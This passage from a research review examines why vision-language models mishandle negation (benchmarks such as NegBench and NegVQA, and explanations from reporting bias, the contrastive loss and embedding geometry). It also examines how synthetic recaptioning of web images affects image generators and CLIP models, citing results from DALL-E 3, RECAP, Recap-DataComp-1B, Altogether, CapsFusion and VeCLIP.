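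| Fine-tuning data | Ordinary retrieval | Retrieval with negation | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.8 | 48.0 | 39.2 |
| Original web captions | 58.8 | 54.5 | 34.7 |
| Captions with negation | 58.5 | 57.8 | 47.3 |
| Captions with negation and multiple choice | 54.2 | 51.9 | 54.4 |

More training on the original captions lowered the multiple-choice score, so the captions with negation account for the gain of 12.6 points (from 34.7 to 47.3). Omission is therefore part of the cause. But 47.3% is closer to guessing than to a perfect score, even though the model was trained on roughly fifteen times as many negated captions as all of LAION-2B is estimated to contain. A simple shortage of examples can't easily explain the remaining errors, though the synthetic captions may be less varied than human ones, or wrong.

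Multiple-choice training raised the score further, and reached 59.4% when used alone. This training also used about 40 million captions that the contrastive run didn't include, so the gain could come from the new loss, the new captions, or both.

The retrieval scores are less reliable because NegBench accepts only one photo per query, while many may fit a description that excludes a handbag, as Sammani, Chamiti and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models*. They instead had a vision-language model check whether the top result fitted the rest of the query and lacked the excluded object. By this standard, CLIP succeeded 40.3% of the time and the version fine-tuned on NegBench's data 43.8%. Fine-tuning raised the success rate more on their own set of 900 short queries, from 44.9% to 53.1%.

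### What the contrastive loss rewards

The rival explanation is that a contrastive model can ignore "no", as it can ignore "left of", because the main nouns are usually enough to pick out the right caption. For each image, the loss function converts the model's scores for all the captions in the batch into shares that add up to 1, and the loss is −ln(share of the right caption). If the nouns already bring that share close to 1, learning what "no" means can reduce the loss only slightly.

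Suppose a photo of an empty beach has the caption "a beach with no people", and the other captions in the batch are about shoes, dogs and kitchens. The word "beach" might be enough to give the right caption a probability of 0.99, in which case understanding "no" could reduce the loss by only 0.01. Now add a photo of a busy beach with the caption "a beach with people". A model that ignores "no" gives each beach caption a probability of about a half, and the loss rises to 0.69. Only the second batch creates much pressure to learn the word, and such pairs seldom occur together by chance.

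In *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words*, Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022) had already argued that contrastive training gives a model little incentive to learn grammar, because matching captions to images hardly requires it. When they shuffled the words in COCO and Flickr30K captions, most models still matched them to images nearly as well.

To fix this, they added hard negatives to each batch: similar photos, and captions with words swapped, such as a horse drinking the grass. Fine-tuning CLIP this way produced NegCLIP, which picked the correctly ordered COCO caption out of five versions 86% of the time, up from 46%. The "Neg" stands for negatives, not negation, and swapping words doesn't teach a model what "not" means. NegCLIP scored only 28.6% on NegBench's multiple-choice questions, well below the original CLIP. On pairs of generated images that differ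 by a single object, adding negation to the captions cut NegCLIP's retrieval score by 23.0 points. Hard negatives seem to teach a model the contrast they contain but help little with other contrasts.

The two explanations overlap. NegBench's multiple-choice loss uses the same formula as the image-to-caption half of the contrastive loss, but compares different captions. Ordinary captions rarely include "no", and people don't write false captions to go with their true ones. Reporting bias therefore makes the word rare and removes most of the comparisons in which it would distinguish the right caption from a wrong one.

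### Chest X-rays, where absence is worth reporting

Radiologists often write that a disease is absent, because the doctor who ordered the scan wants to know whether the patient has it. Models trained on X-ray reports therefore see many examples of negation. Yet introducing negation into NegBench's X-ray questions lowered the accuracy of two medical models by 15.8 and 33.2 points, which suggests that the omission of negation from captions is not the only problem.

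Kim and Lee (2026), in *Bi-MCQ*, argue from such failures that the problem is structural, not just a lack of data. They cite NegBench in support, although Alhamoud and colleagues themselves blamed the training data. Kim and Lee tested three medical models on "There is [disease]" and "There is no [disease]". For each statement, they measured the probability that a model gives a matching image a higher score than a non-matching one, so guessing gives 0.5.

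| Model | Affirmative | Negative | Negative after Bi-MCQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARZero | 0.811 | 0.429 | 0.836 |
| MedKLIP | 0.687 | 0.340 | 0.822 |
| KAD | 0.788 | 0.242 | 0.822 |

For MedKLIP and KAD, the affirmative and negative scores before fine-tuning add up to about 1, again as expected if the models ignored "no". Scarcity is a weaker explanation here, but it remains possible because Kim and Lee did not count the negations in the models' original training data.

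Their fine-tuning experiment is more informative. It uses ChestXray14, a collection of 112,120 X-rays labelled for 14 diseases, and turns the labels into sentences. Most patients don't have most diseases, so a statement such as "no evidence of disease" fits many images. Kim and Lee argue that a contrastive model learns very little from matching such a statement to one image. Bi-MCQ instead makes the model choose between affirmative, negative and mixed statements about the same image, and between images for a given statement.

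Contrastive fine-tuning of CARZero on both affirmative and negative sentences improved its negative score, but that score stayed below the affirmative one. Bi-MCQ reduced the gap by a further 0.12 on average across four datasets. This comparison tests the objective better than NegBench's does, because both methods used the same images and labels. Bi-MCQ also gives each direction of matching its own attention module, but CARZero still reached 0.838 on negative statements with a shared module. The gain therefore seems to come mainly from which statements and images compete.

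The improvement didn't always carry over to images from other hospitals. On the external PadChest dataset, CARZero's negative score rose from 0.393 to 0.811, but MedKLIP's barely changed and KAD's fell slightly.

### Can one vector represent "not"?

CLIP turns every image and caption into a vector of length 1 and scores a match by their dot product. Kang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Is CLIP ideal?*, argue that no amount of training can make this work for negation. They require the caption "not x" to be less similar to "x" than to any other text. Together with their other conditions, this forces the vector for "not x" to be the exact opposite of the one for "x":

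t(not x) = −t(x)

The two minus signs then cancel when one compares two negated captions:

t(not x) · t(not y) = t(x) · t(y)

But Kang and colleagues also require "not a cat" and "not a dog" to be more alike than "a cat" and "a dog", since most things are neither. The two conditions can't both hold. *SpaceVLM* (2025) likewise argues that a single vector can't represent negation, no matter how much fine-tuning data is used.

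The proof depends on all these conditions, but a search for photos without cats needs much less. If the text encoder produced −t(x) for "no x", the query "no cat" would rank photos in the reverse order of "a cat", and CLIP would do equally well on both. The single-vector format may limit more complicated queries, but it doesn't explain why CLIP scores 12% on simple ones.

Alshehri, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity Is Not Logic*, ran almost exactly this test on COCO. For "a [object]", CLIP scored a photo containing the object above one without it 88% of the time. For "no [object]", it ranked the photo without the object higher only 11.2% of the time, where chance is 50%. Five fine-tuned versions scored between 9.3% and 19.0% on "no [object]". The best was NegationCLIP, from *Know "No" Better* (2025), whose text encoder was trained on generated captions containing negation.

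The CLIP model fine-tuned on all of NegBench's data scored 12.7%, so the training that had raised its multiple-choice score by 15 points made almost no difference here. This may be because its multiple-choice training compared captions for a given image, but never images for a given caption.

CLIP does, however, register the word "no". Sammani and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of CLIP's text encoder, and it distinguished ordinary captions from negated ones at least 99% of the time. That result could mean only that the encoder records the word's presence, but shifting the encoder's activity in the direction the classifier had found also raised success on their short queries from 44.9% to 54.3%. The method used 4,000 captions and their negated versions, without images or fine-tuning of CLIP, and slightly outperformed the model fine-tuned on NegBench's data.

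Alshehri and colleagues did something similar by splitting each caption's vector into the part that its object names account for and the remainder. Amplifying the remainder raised the score for "no [object]" from about 12% to 66%. This didn't work for "neither A nor B", because the remainder favoured photos that contained the objects.

CLIP had therefore learned something about "no" from ordinary captions, but the effect was too weak to change which image matched. This fits the argument about batches, in which using the word reduces the loss very little. Alshehri and colleagues instead blame the scoring rule. In their repair, a language model splits the query into its parts, CLIP scores each object separately, and a simple formula reverses the score of anything the query excludes. This raised CLIP's multiple-choice score on NegBench to 60.3% without retraining, compared with 54.4% from fine-tuning.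 It is a good repair but weaker evidence about the cause, because an encoder trained differently could itself have reversed the vector.

### Models that answer in words

Generative models make mistakes with negation, and the contrastive loss can't be the direct cause, because these models learn to predict words rather than to match captions to images within a batch. *NegVQA* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to negate 7,379 questions about images, turning "Who wrote this book?" into "Who did not write this book?". Each question has two possible answers, and negation swaps which one is right. Across 20 models, accuracy was on average 29.7 points lower on the negated questions. The best model, Molmo-72B, scored 74.5%, compared with 89% for people on a sample of 100 questions.

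Zhang and colleagues also report a hint of a U-shape, in which larger models in a family first do worse and then better. Their explanation is that small models ignore "not", and that ignoring it costs more as a model gets better at the original question. Only the largest models handle the negation itself. A simple formula captures the idea. If a model answers the original question correctly with probability *a*, and takes account of "not" with probability *n*, its expected score on the negated question is:

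*na* + (1 − *n*)(1 − *a*)

When *n* is zero, this equals 1 − *a*, the same inversion as in CLIP. The last column below estimates *n* from the published scores.

| Model | Original questions | Negated questions | Implied use of "not" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambrian-8B | 83.8% | 55.7% | 58% |
| Cambrian-13B | 83.6% | 50.3% | 50% |
| Cambrian-34B | 87.4% | 59.9% | 63% |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 85.4% | 53.4% | 55% |
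| Qwen2-VL-7B | 88.8% | 57.2% | 59% |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 92.2% | 72.7% | 77% |

The explanation doesn't fit Cambrian well. Its middle model was no better at the original questions than the smallest, so the dip must come from ignoring "not" more. Qwen2-VL and Molmo improved with each increase in size. The more consistent result is that the largest models do best.

A lack of negated captions can't fully explain these failures either, because text-only language models share them. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) tested six such models. All were highly sensitive to negation but much less accurate on negated prompts than on positive ones (64.0% versus 88.7% for Qwen3, for example). "Not" is common in ordinary text, so these models saw plenty of examples of it.

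Newer and larger models still have trouble with negation. In *What "Not" to Detect* (2025), Qwen2.5-VL-7B was worse at locating objects from negated descriptions than Grounding-DINO, a much smaller detector. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) reports answer-change rates on two sets of negated visual questions of 61.4% and 57.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, and 77.5% and 72.5% for Google's older open model Gemma 3-27B. The same study reduced negation failures with a training objective that adapts to the model's confidence, so the choice of objective can matter for generative models too.

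## DALL-E 3: rewriting captions to train an image generator

Most of the models discussed so far start with an image and choose or write words for it. An image generator does the reverse, learning from captioned images to turn a text prompt into a picture. Omissions in the captions therefore harm it in a different way.

In the invented banana data, 882 of the 922 captions without a colour belong to yellow bananas. A generator that learned this data perfectly would, given the prompt "a banana", produce a yellow one 96% of the time, close to the true 90%. But it would get little training in following instructions about colour, because "yellow" appears in only 18 captions. As Chen, Deng and colleagues (2026) describe in *Scaling Properties of Text Conditioning in Visual Generation*, anything a caption omits is still in the pixels, but the model gets no text to connect it with.

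In *Improving Image Generation with Better Captions* (2023), Betker, Goh and colleagues at OpenAI suggested that poor captions were the reason image generators often ignored parts of a prompt. People who caption pictures, they wrote, describe the subject simply and often leave out:

- objects such as the sink in a kitchen or a stop sign along a pavement
- where things are and how many there are
- common-sense details such as colours and sizes
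- any text that appears in the image.

They gave no figures for how often this happens, though the second and third items match what other researchers have measured. They also noted that alt-text is often wrong or irrelevant, and sometimes just an advertisement. They addressed these problems by training a model to write better captions, then training DALL-E 3 on those captions.

### A captioner that gives details

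The captioner is a language model that predicts each word of a caption from the words before it and a compressed representation of the image produced by CLIP. Betker and colleagues first trained it on captioned images from their existing dataset. It captioned well but showed a "reluctance to describe details", as expected of a model trained to copy human captions.

They then fine-tuned the captioner on a small set of captions that described only the main subject of each image. They repeated the process with long, descriptive captions, which also covered the surroundings, background, visible text, style and colours. They ran both versions on every training image, so each image had a short and a descriptive synthetic caption in addition to its original caption.

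One example in the paper is a picture of a bathtub whose alt-text was an advertisement for a plumbing shop. The short synthetic caption describes a white modern bathtub on a wooden floor. The descriptive one has 75 words and mentions three lights hanging above the tub, a count and a position that most people would leave out. It also describes the lights as "adding a touch of sophistication", so some of the extra length is padding. For a picture of a jar, the short synthetic caption gives the contents as rhubarb liqueur, while the descriptive one gives them as pieces of rhubarb waiting to be pickled.

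A generator trained only on synthetic captions might learn the captioner's habits, such as always starting with "a" or ending with a full stop, and do badly on prompts written differently. To reduce this risk, Betker and colleagues chose between an image's original and synthetic captions at random, with a fixed probability, each time the image came up in training.

### Testing the new captions

Betker and colleagues trained three otherwise identical generators on the same images. One used only the original captions, one used 95% short synthetic captions, and one used 95% descriptive synthetic ones. Each generator then produced 50,000 images from a separate set of captions, and the researchers used CLIP scores to measure how well the images matched those captions. Both generators trained on synthetic captions scored slightly higher than the one trained without them when the test used original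 captions, and much higher when it used descriptive captions.

To find the best mixture, they trained four more generators with 65%, 80%, 90% and 95% descriptive synthetic captions. The 65% version fell so far behind that they stopped testing it midway. Among the others, a higher share of synthetic captions always gave a higher score, though the differences were well under a point. DALL-E 3 used 95% synthetic captions and 5% human-written originals. They report no generator trained on 100% synthetic captions, so the experiment doesn't show whether keeping the originals helped.

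The CLIP score measures these improvements poorly. CLIP itself learned from web captions, and Kamath and colleagues found that models of its kind are barely better than chance at identifying position, so a generator that put the dog on the wrong side of the cat would probably score almost as high. CLIP also processes at most 77 tokens (words or pieces of words), so the score would not have reflected the end of captions as long as the one for the bathtub. The captioner also used CLIP to process images, which may have raised the scores for descriptive captions.

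Other tests showed a larger gain for the finished DALL-E 3. On COCO captions, its CLIP score was 32.0, against 31.4 for DALL-E 2. On DrawBench, a set of difficult prompts, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images rated 70.4% of DALL-E 3's pictures correct, compared with 49.0% of DALL-E 2's. Its ratings were no better than chance for some kinds of prompt, including those that specify a number of objects, so Betker and colleagues also asked people, who preferred DALL-E 3 too. But DALL-E 3 was larger than the models in the caption experiments and had many other improvements, so Betker and colleagues warn against attributing its gains over DALL-E 2 to synthetic captions.

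### Separating omission from irrelevance

A Google study from the same period, *A Picture is Worth a Thousand Words* (Segalis, Valevski and colleagues, 2023), isolated the effect of captions better. The team used a method called RECAP to improve Stable Diffusion 1.4, an open image generator trained on LAION. They started with PaLI, a Google captioning model whose captions were accurate but terse. Human raters wrote one short and one detailed caption for each of 100 images, and the team fine-tuned PaLI on these captions. They then used it to recaption 10 million LAION photos and trained Stable Diffusion further on the photos with their new captions.

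A hundred images are far too few to teach a captioner what things look like, so PaLI must already have been able to recognise most of the details it left out. The new examples mainly taught it to mention them.

The study's control was a copy of Stable Diffusion trained further, for the same length of time, on the same 10 million photos with their original alt-text. Human raters judged whether images generated from COCO captions followed the prompt without major deformities. The original Stable Diffusion succeeded 29.25% of the time, the control 33.4% and the model trained on the new captions 48.06%. About 15 of the 19 points gained therefore came from the captions, and the rest from extra training on those photos. On DrawBench, the three models scored 15.6%, 13.2% and 22.1%, respectively.

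Segalis and colleagues also trained separate models on the short and long captions. In the table, object accuracy is how often a detector finds the objects named in the prompt. The position score measures whether CLIP matches the image to the right positional word better than to a wrong one. FID measures how far a set of generated images is from a set of real photos, so lower is better.

| Training captions | Average words | Object accuracy | Counting error | Position score | FID |
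|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | – | 78.9 | 1.44 | 57.6 | 17.87 |
| Original alt-text | 11.4 | 79.0 | 1.47 | 57.4 | 17.53 |
| Short synthetic | 5.9 | 79.8 | 1.43 | 60.0 | 14.85 |
| Long synthetic | 21.3 | 84.6 | 1.32 | 63.3 | 15.61 |
| Half short, half long | – | 84.3 | 1.32 | 62.4 | 14.84 |
| Real photos | – | 90.0 | 1.05 | 100.0 | 2.62 |

Alt-text is often irrelevant to the image as well as incomplete. The short captions describe the picture, but they are about half as long as the alt-text and still incomplete. Training on them made the generated images more like real photos but hardly changed object accuracy or counting. Those improved only with the long captions, which is good evidence that omission was a separate problem from irrelevance.

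The long captions still closed less than a third of the gap in counting between Stable Diffusion and real photos. The position score is less trustworthy because it relies on CLIP. Segalis and colleagues caution that another CLIP-based measure favours Stable Diffusion, which uses CLIP to encode its prompts. By that measure, Stable Diffusion's images matched their captions better than real photos did.

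### Errors pass from captioner to generator

DALL-E 3 remained unreliable with phrases such as "to the left of", "underneath" and "behind". Betker and colleagues attribute this to their captioner, which was unreliable about the positions of objects. Longer captions don't help if the captioner gets the extra details wrong. The paper doesn't explain why the captioner was bad at positions, but it was trained mostly on human captions and used CLIP to encode images, and either could be the cause.

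The captioner was also unreliable at naming species. It often invented a genus and species for botanical drawings of flowers, even when the correct name was printed on the drawing. For birds, it either made up the species or didn't give one. DALL-E 3 was correspondingly unreliable when asked for a particular plant, such as *Arum dioscoridis*. In one of Segalis and colleagues' examples, the alt-text identifies a motorcycle as a Ducati, but the short synthetic caption calls it a Benelli, which teaches the generator a false make in a way that a human caption omitting the make would not.

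The generator can also pick up strengths from its captions. Betker and colleagues took special care that their captioner included prominent words visible in an image, and as a result DALL-E 3 could write text in its pictures. It often dropped or added letters, though, and they suspected that the part of the model that processes prompts caused these errors.

Cheng, Patel and Yang (2024), in *Precision or Recall?*, compared the damage from wrong and missing details in captions. They used about 8,000 images for which people had described both the whole scene and separate regions. To vary completeness, they gave each image between zero and three region descriptions besides the main caption. To vary accuracy, they had a language model alter some of the sentences, usually leaving them mostly true. They fine-tuned a generator on each combination and tested it on colours, shapes, textures, positions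 and other relations.

| Captions | Average score | Position score |
|---|---|---|
| Altered, no added detail | 0.238 | 0.088 |
| Altered, three added descriptions | 0.300 | 0.173 |
| Accurate, no added detail | 0.320 | 0.151 |
| Accurate, three added descriptions | 0.347 | 0.199 |

On average, short accurate captions worked better than long ones with mistakes, so Cheng and colleagues conclude that accuracy matters more than completeness. On position alone, however, the long captions did slightly better. Position is one of the things people mention least, so it makes sense that extra detail would help most there.

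Their results with machine captions were similar. BLIP-2 named about two things per caption and was right 93% of the time. Its captions were better training data than those of a captioner that named over six and was right 83% of the time. LLaVA, whose captions were the best training data of the three, was in between on both counts, though a version of LLaVA was also used to check accuracy.

### Prompts are as terse as captions

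DALL-E 3 was trained almost entirely on paragraph-length captions, which created a new problem because users often write short prompts like "a bird scaring a scarecrow". Betker and colleagues solved this by having GPT-4 expand each prompt before DALL-E 3 generated the image. For the scarecrow prompt, GPT-4 added a sunlit field, tattered clothes, a straw hat and a bird with an impressive wingspan.

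On DrawBench, expanding the prompts raised DALL-E 3's score from 70.4% to 81.0%. The judge saw only the original prompts, so the higher score means the images matched the users' requests better. Scores for DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion XL rose by only 3.4 and 4.2 points.

More recent experiments suggest that much of the problem is length rather than missing information. *i1* (Zeng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes an image generator from Princeton University whose weights, data and code are all public, along with more than 300 experiments on how to train it. In one set, the team trained small generators on different mixtures of short and long synthetic captions, then tested them on GenEval, which uses very short prompts and gives scores from 0 to 1.

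| Long captions in training | Original prompts | Prompts repeated 12 times | Prompts rewritten at length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.47 | 0.34 | 0.60 |
| 20% | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| 40% | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| 60% | 0.37 | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| 80% | 0.26 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| 100% | 0.17 | 0.49 | 0.73 |

Repeating a prompt adds no information, yet it raised the score of the generator trained only on long captions from 0.17 to 0.49. That is more than half of the gain from having a language model rewrite the prompt as a paragraph. Zeng and colleagues chose to train i1 only on long captions and to rewrite every prompt. By their figures, training on 60% long captions would have scored just as well on this test with rewritten prompts and much better with the original ones, though they consider the test a doubtful guide to a model's abilities.

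People leave details out of captions and prompts for partly different reasons. If a caption doesn't mention a man's hair, the photo still shows it, but if a prompt doesn't mention it, the user may expect something ordinary or may not care. OpenAI's instructions to GPT-4 asked for "extremely detailed" descriptions and included an example that expanded "a man holding a sword" into a pale figure with long white hair in a dark forest. A user who wanted white hair would probably have asked for it, because people tend to mention unusual details. This kind of expansion fills in missing details with whatever makes a striking picture, whereas a human listener would assume something typical.

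For some requests, the user wants the software to make these decisions. In *MOSS-Image Technical Report*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested an open generator on requests for posters, infographics and app screens, which leave most of the content unspecified. Having a language model expand the requests raised the generator's rating with human judges from 1,082 to 1,541 on the Elo scale used in chess. With a gap that size, the higher-rated version would be expected to win about 93% of direct comparisons. The researchers acknowledge that their own system for expanding requests, which uses GPT-6, can introduce factual errors that the generator then reproduces in the image.

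### Recaptioning in 2026

According to Zeng and colleagues, most text-to-image models since DALL-E 3 have used synthetic captions in training. (Developers also recaption data for models that read images, where the effects are different.) Developers still don't agree on what share of the original captions to keep. DALL-E 3 used 5%, MOSS-Image uses 20%, and i1 uses none. *On the Scalability of Diffusion-based Text-to-Image Generation* (2024) describes a model that used the alt-text half the time and one of five synthetic captions the other half.

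Captioners have improved since 2023, but the choice of captioner still matters. Zeng and colleagues compared five versions of Qwen, an open vision-language model, giving each the same images and the same instruction to describe them in detail. The image generators trained on their captions differed substantially, and the captioners that led to better generators also tended to write longer captions.

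They also tried giving each image five long captions instead of one, which could cover more of the details that a single caption omits. The benefit was modest. The score on one test of following prompts rose from 50.8 to 51.9, while the score on another fell from 83.7 to 83.6. Extra captions helped more when there were few images. The final i1 model used five captions per image for most of its datasets and one or two for the rest.

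Like many generators, i1 trains on square images, so a caption written for the full photo might mention a dog at the edge that cropping removes. This is the reverse of reporting bias, because the caption mentions something the image doesn't show. Zeng and colleagues therefore cropped each image before captioning it. Captioning before cropping gave about the same scores, and they kept the early crop mainly because captioning smaller images is faster.

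Several developers now give the captioner information that it can't reliably get from the picture. For images with a lot of text, Zeng and colleagues supplied the correct wording so that the captioner would make up less. The captioner for MOSS-Image receives the original caption as well as the image, so it could in principle keep the name of a plant or a motorcycle. *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes "knowledge captions", which add background information that isn't visible in the image.

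*Nucleus-Image* (2026) describes a more selective approach that uses a CLIP-based score to decide whether to keep, improve or replace an image's alt-text. Such a score is better at catching irrelevant captions than incomplete ones. For example, "a dog" fits a photo of a dog in a kitchen quite well, even though it leaves out the kitchen.

Chen and colleagues trained generators on the same images with captions of different lengths and formats. Longer prose soon stopped helping, partly because their longer captions elaborated on the same objects and relations instead of adding new ones. Captions divided into named fields, such as position, attributes and lighting, kept helping as the number of fields grew. A field for position draws out that detail, as a direct question would from a human annotator.

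The generator then needs prompts with the same fields, which hardly any user will write. Chen and colleagues have a language model fill them in with guesses at whatever the user left unsaid. Larger language models did this better, which improved the images.

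## Recaptioning a billion web images: what synthetic captions add and what they lose

OpenAI kept DALL-E 3's captioner and training data private. In *What If We Recaption Billions of Web Images with LLaMA-3?*, Li, Tu and colleagues (2024) did similar work openly. They generated new captions for about 1.3 billion images in DataComp-1B, an open collection of web images with alt-text, and called the result Recap-DataComp-1B. They used it to train image generators, as OpenAI had, and also contrastive models. The contrastive models needed the original captions as well as the new ones.

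The captioner was LLaVA-1.5 with a stronger language model, Meta's LLaMA-3 8B. It received each image without its alt-text, along with a prompt to write a detailed caption that was "as descriptive as possible".

### A small gray and yellow bird

One photo in the collection, of a bird on a branch, has the alt-text "Western Kingbird". The new caption describes "a small, gray and yellow bird with a black beak and black eyes". It adds the colours, which the alt-text writer had no need to mention because anyone can see them, but loses the species, which most people couldn't work out from the photo. Similarly, for a photo labelled "Eldora Speedway (OH) 6/8", the new caption gives the order, colours and numbers of the racing cars but not the name of the track.

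A synthetic caption can keep a name that is written in the picture. The captioner correctly read "Cafe Van Gogh" from a sign in a photo whose alt-text had misspelled it. A photo of a kingbird usually has no text naming the bird, so the captioner can't get the name that way.

The average caption grew from 10.2 to 49.4 words. Li and colleagues also report a richer vocabulary, citing the new captions' 82.86% share of all the words in the two sets combined. Length alone explains that share. The new captions would supply 49.4 of every 59.6 words, or about 82.9%, even if they repeated the same few words.

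GPT-4V rated the new captions higher than the old ones for fluency and for how well they matched the image, at 4.14 out of 5 against 3.71. This rating doesn't measure the loss of a name, because "a small, gray and yellow bird" is still fluent and true.

### What CLIP gains and loses

Li and colleagues then trained CLIP models on different random mixtures of original and new captions, as Betker and colleagues had done with DALL-E 3. The table shows results from two kinds of test. On ImageNet, the model has to choose the right name for an image from 1,000 categories, including many breeds and species. On COCO, it has to find the right caption for an image, or the right image for a caption.

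| Share of original captions | ImageNet | Caption for image | Image for caption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.7 | 57.3 | 37.7 |
| 90% | 69.2 | 60.6 | 41.1 |
| 80% | 69.2 | 61.5 | 42.2 |
| 50% | 67.2 | 61.9 | 42.7 |
| 20% | 62.5 | 61.7 | 41.4 |
| 10% | 58.4 | 60.9 | 40.5 |
| 0% | 36.0 | 53.0 | 34.1 |
| Both captions joined together | 43.3 | 57.8 | 35.6 |

Replacing a tenth of the alt-text improved matching by more than three points, and the gain held with as little as a tenth of the alt-text left. Removing that last tenth lowered the ImageNet score by 22 points and erased the gains on COCO. Li and colleagues chose 80% original captions for their other CLIP experiments.

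With that mixture, the model's score on a test of matching attributes to objects also rose, from 57.1% to 66.4%. NegCLIP had made a similar gain by training on hard negatives. On Urban1K, which uses long captions, the share of images matched to the right caption rose from 53.2% to 85.0%. GPT-4V wrote the Urban1K captions, so some of that increase may come from familiarity with model-written text.

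### Missing names or an unfamiliar format?

The ImageNet score may have collapsed because the new captions lack the names of things, or because a model trained only on paragraphs does badly with a prompt like "a photo of a kingbird". The last row of the table is evidence for the second explanation. Joining the two captions keeps every name in the alt-text, yet the model trained on them scored only 43.3.

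In *Revisit Large-Scale Image-Caption Data in Pre-training Multimodal Foundation Models*, Lai, Saveris and colleagues at Apple (2025) found more evidence that format matters. They built a captioner that wrote captions of several lengths and used it on 300 million web images. CLIP scored 65.7% on ImageNet when trained on the alt-text, 49.1% on short synthetic captions and 27.3% on descriptive ones of about 40 to 60 tokens. The descriptive captions mention more distinct things than the short ones, so a lack of content can't explain the lower score.

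They then used ImageNet's own labels to train a simple classifier on the image features from each CLIP model. The model trained on descriptive captions reached 75.7%, close to the 78.3% for the one trained on alt-text. Its image encoder could tell the categories apart almost as well, but the model had not learned to connect them to short names.

Isolating the effect of the names requires captions in the same style with and without them. Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024) come close in *Altogether*. They reasoned that the person who posts an image probably knows best what it shows, so a captioner should edit the alt-text instead of ignoring it. Human annotators edited the alt-text of 23,000 images in rounds. In one example, "common iguana, 06/01/2004" becomes a description of an iguana with a grey head and a green body, climbing on a branch. A captioner trained on these edits uses both the image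 and its alt-text, but can also work from the image alone.

The Meta team ran the captioner both ways on 5 billion images and trained a CLIP model on each set of captions. The table gives each CLIP model's accuracy at identifying bird species and aircraft models, and on ImageNet and CIFAR-10, which has only ten everyday categories, such as dogs and trucks.

| Training captions | Birds | Aircraft | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 |
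|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alt-text | 66.5 | 27.9 | 68.1 | 93.1 |
| Synthetic, from the image alone | 14.8 | 4.9 | 39.8 | 88.6 |
| Synthetic, from image and alt-text | 47.7 | 14.7 | 52.8 | 90.4 |
| 85% alt-text, 15% synthetic with alt-text | 67.0 | 25.6 | 68.2 | 92.7 |

CLIP trained on captions generated without the alt-text could still recognise a dog or a truck, but its accuracy on birds fell by more than three quarters. Giving the captioner the alt-text recovered 33 points on birds and only 2 on everyday categories. The names in alt-text therefore matter too, most of all for things that few people can identify by sight.

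Some of that damage comes from errors rather than omissions. Without alt-text, the captioner called a great grey owl a northern saw-whet owl and a spider monkey a white-faced capuchin. When it was given the right name, it used that name. Li and colleagues' captioner wrote "bird" when it couldn't identify the species, but this one was trained on captions full of exact names, so it supplied a name whether or not it was correct.

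### Merging the two kinds of caption

*CapsFusion* (Yu, Sun and colleagues, 2023), an earlier method, combines the two captions after both have been written. Its synthetic captions came from BLIP, an older captioning model, which had reduced "A male Northern Cardinal is feeding a fledgling" to two birds on a branch. Yu and colleagues trace this vagueness to BLIP's training data. In one source, Conceptual Captions, names had been deliberately replaced with general terms, so Justin Timberlake at a festival in Tennessee became a "pop artist" at a festival in a city.

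CapsFusion used ChatGPT to merge a million pairs of captions, each made up of an image's alt-text and a synthetic caption written by BLIP, telling it to keep the facts from the alt-text and the sentence structure of the synthetic caption. A smaller open model was then trained to do the same for 120 million images. A vision-language model trained on 100 million of the merged captions scored 115.7 on CIDEr for COCO, against 85.5 for alt-text and 96.9 for BLIP's captions. On SEED-Bench, which tests a range of visual skills, it scored 49.8%, against 48.7% for alt-text and 43.2% for BLIP's captions. Training on BLIP's captions stopped helping after about 30 million images and then made the model worse.

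*VeCLIP* (Lai, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) applies a similar idea to contrastive models. LLaVA described each image in under 20 words, and a language model merged the description with the alt-text. For a photo with the alt-text "112 Lafayette Dr.", the merged caption described a house with a white roof and a front porch at that address. Training alternated between the merged caption and the alt-text. With 200 million images, this raised the share of COCO images matched to the right caption from 52.2% to 67.2%, and ImageNet accuracy from 63.7% to 64.6%.

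Alternating between alt-text and merged captions was essential. In a smaller experiment with 12 million images, CLIP scored 31.1% on ImageNet with alt-text alone, 21.0% with merged captions alone and 37.5% with both in turn. Even with alternation, some knowledge seems to have been lost. In a test of finding other photos of the same actor, the VeCLIP model trained on 200 million images scored 48.5, compared with 56.5 for ordinary CLIP, although it did much better than CLIP with sketches. Merged captions might drop actors' names, but the experiment doesn't show that this caused the lower score.

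For CLIP, then, merging is a poor substitute for keeping the alt-text. Lai and colleagues confirmed this in 2025. Their model matched 66.7% of COCO images to the right caption when training alternated between short synthetic captions and alt-text, against 54.8% when it used merged captions alone. Yu and colleagues found the reverse for a model that writes text, which scored 115.7 on CIDEr with merged captions and 95.0 with an even mixture of synthetic captions and alt-text. A model that learns to produce captions copies the style of its training captions, and half of that mixture was raw alt-text.

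### Different captions for different models

The 2025 study tested which captions suit each type of model. For CLIP, mixing alt-text with every kind of synthetic caption worked best for matching images and text, while mixing it with only short synthetic captions worked best on ImageNet. In mixes of alt-text and short captions, about 40% to 50% alt-text gave the best results. Xu and colleagues preferred 85% alt-text and Li and colleagues 80%, so no single ratio is best everywhere, presumably because it depends on how long the synthetic captions are and how good the alt-text is. When Lai and colleagues used a collection already filtered for good alt-text, adding synthetic captions still improved matching on COCO but lowered ImageNet accuracy from 76.1% to 72.5%.

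Image generators trained on a mix of descriptive captions and alt-text scored highest on GenEval, at 67.4, against 62.3 for alt-text alone and 59.1 for descriptive captions alone. The last score reflects the same trouble with short prompts that Zeng and colleagues had found. Li and colleagues also found that a generator trained entirely on new captions made more realistic images than one trained on alt-text when the prompts were long, but less realistic ones when the prompts were ordinary COCO captions. Xu and colleagues, who used a different measure, found no benefit in keeping any alt-text once the captioner had taken it into account.

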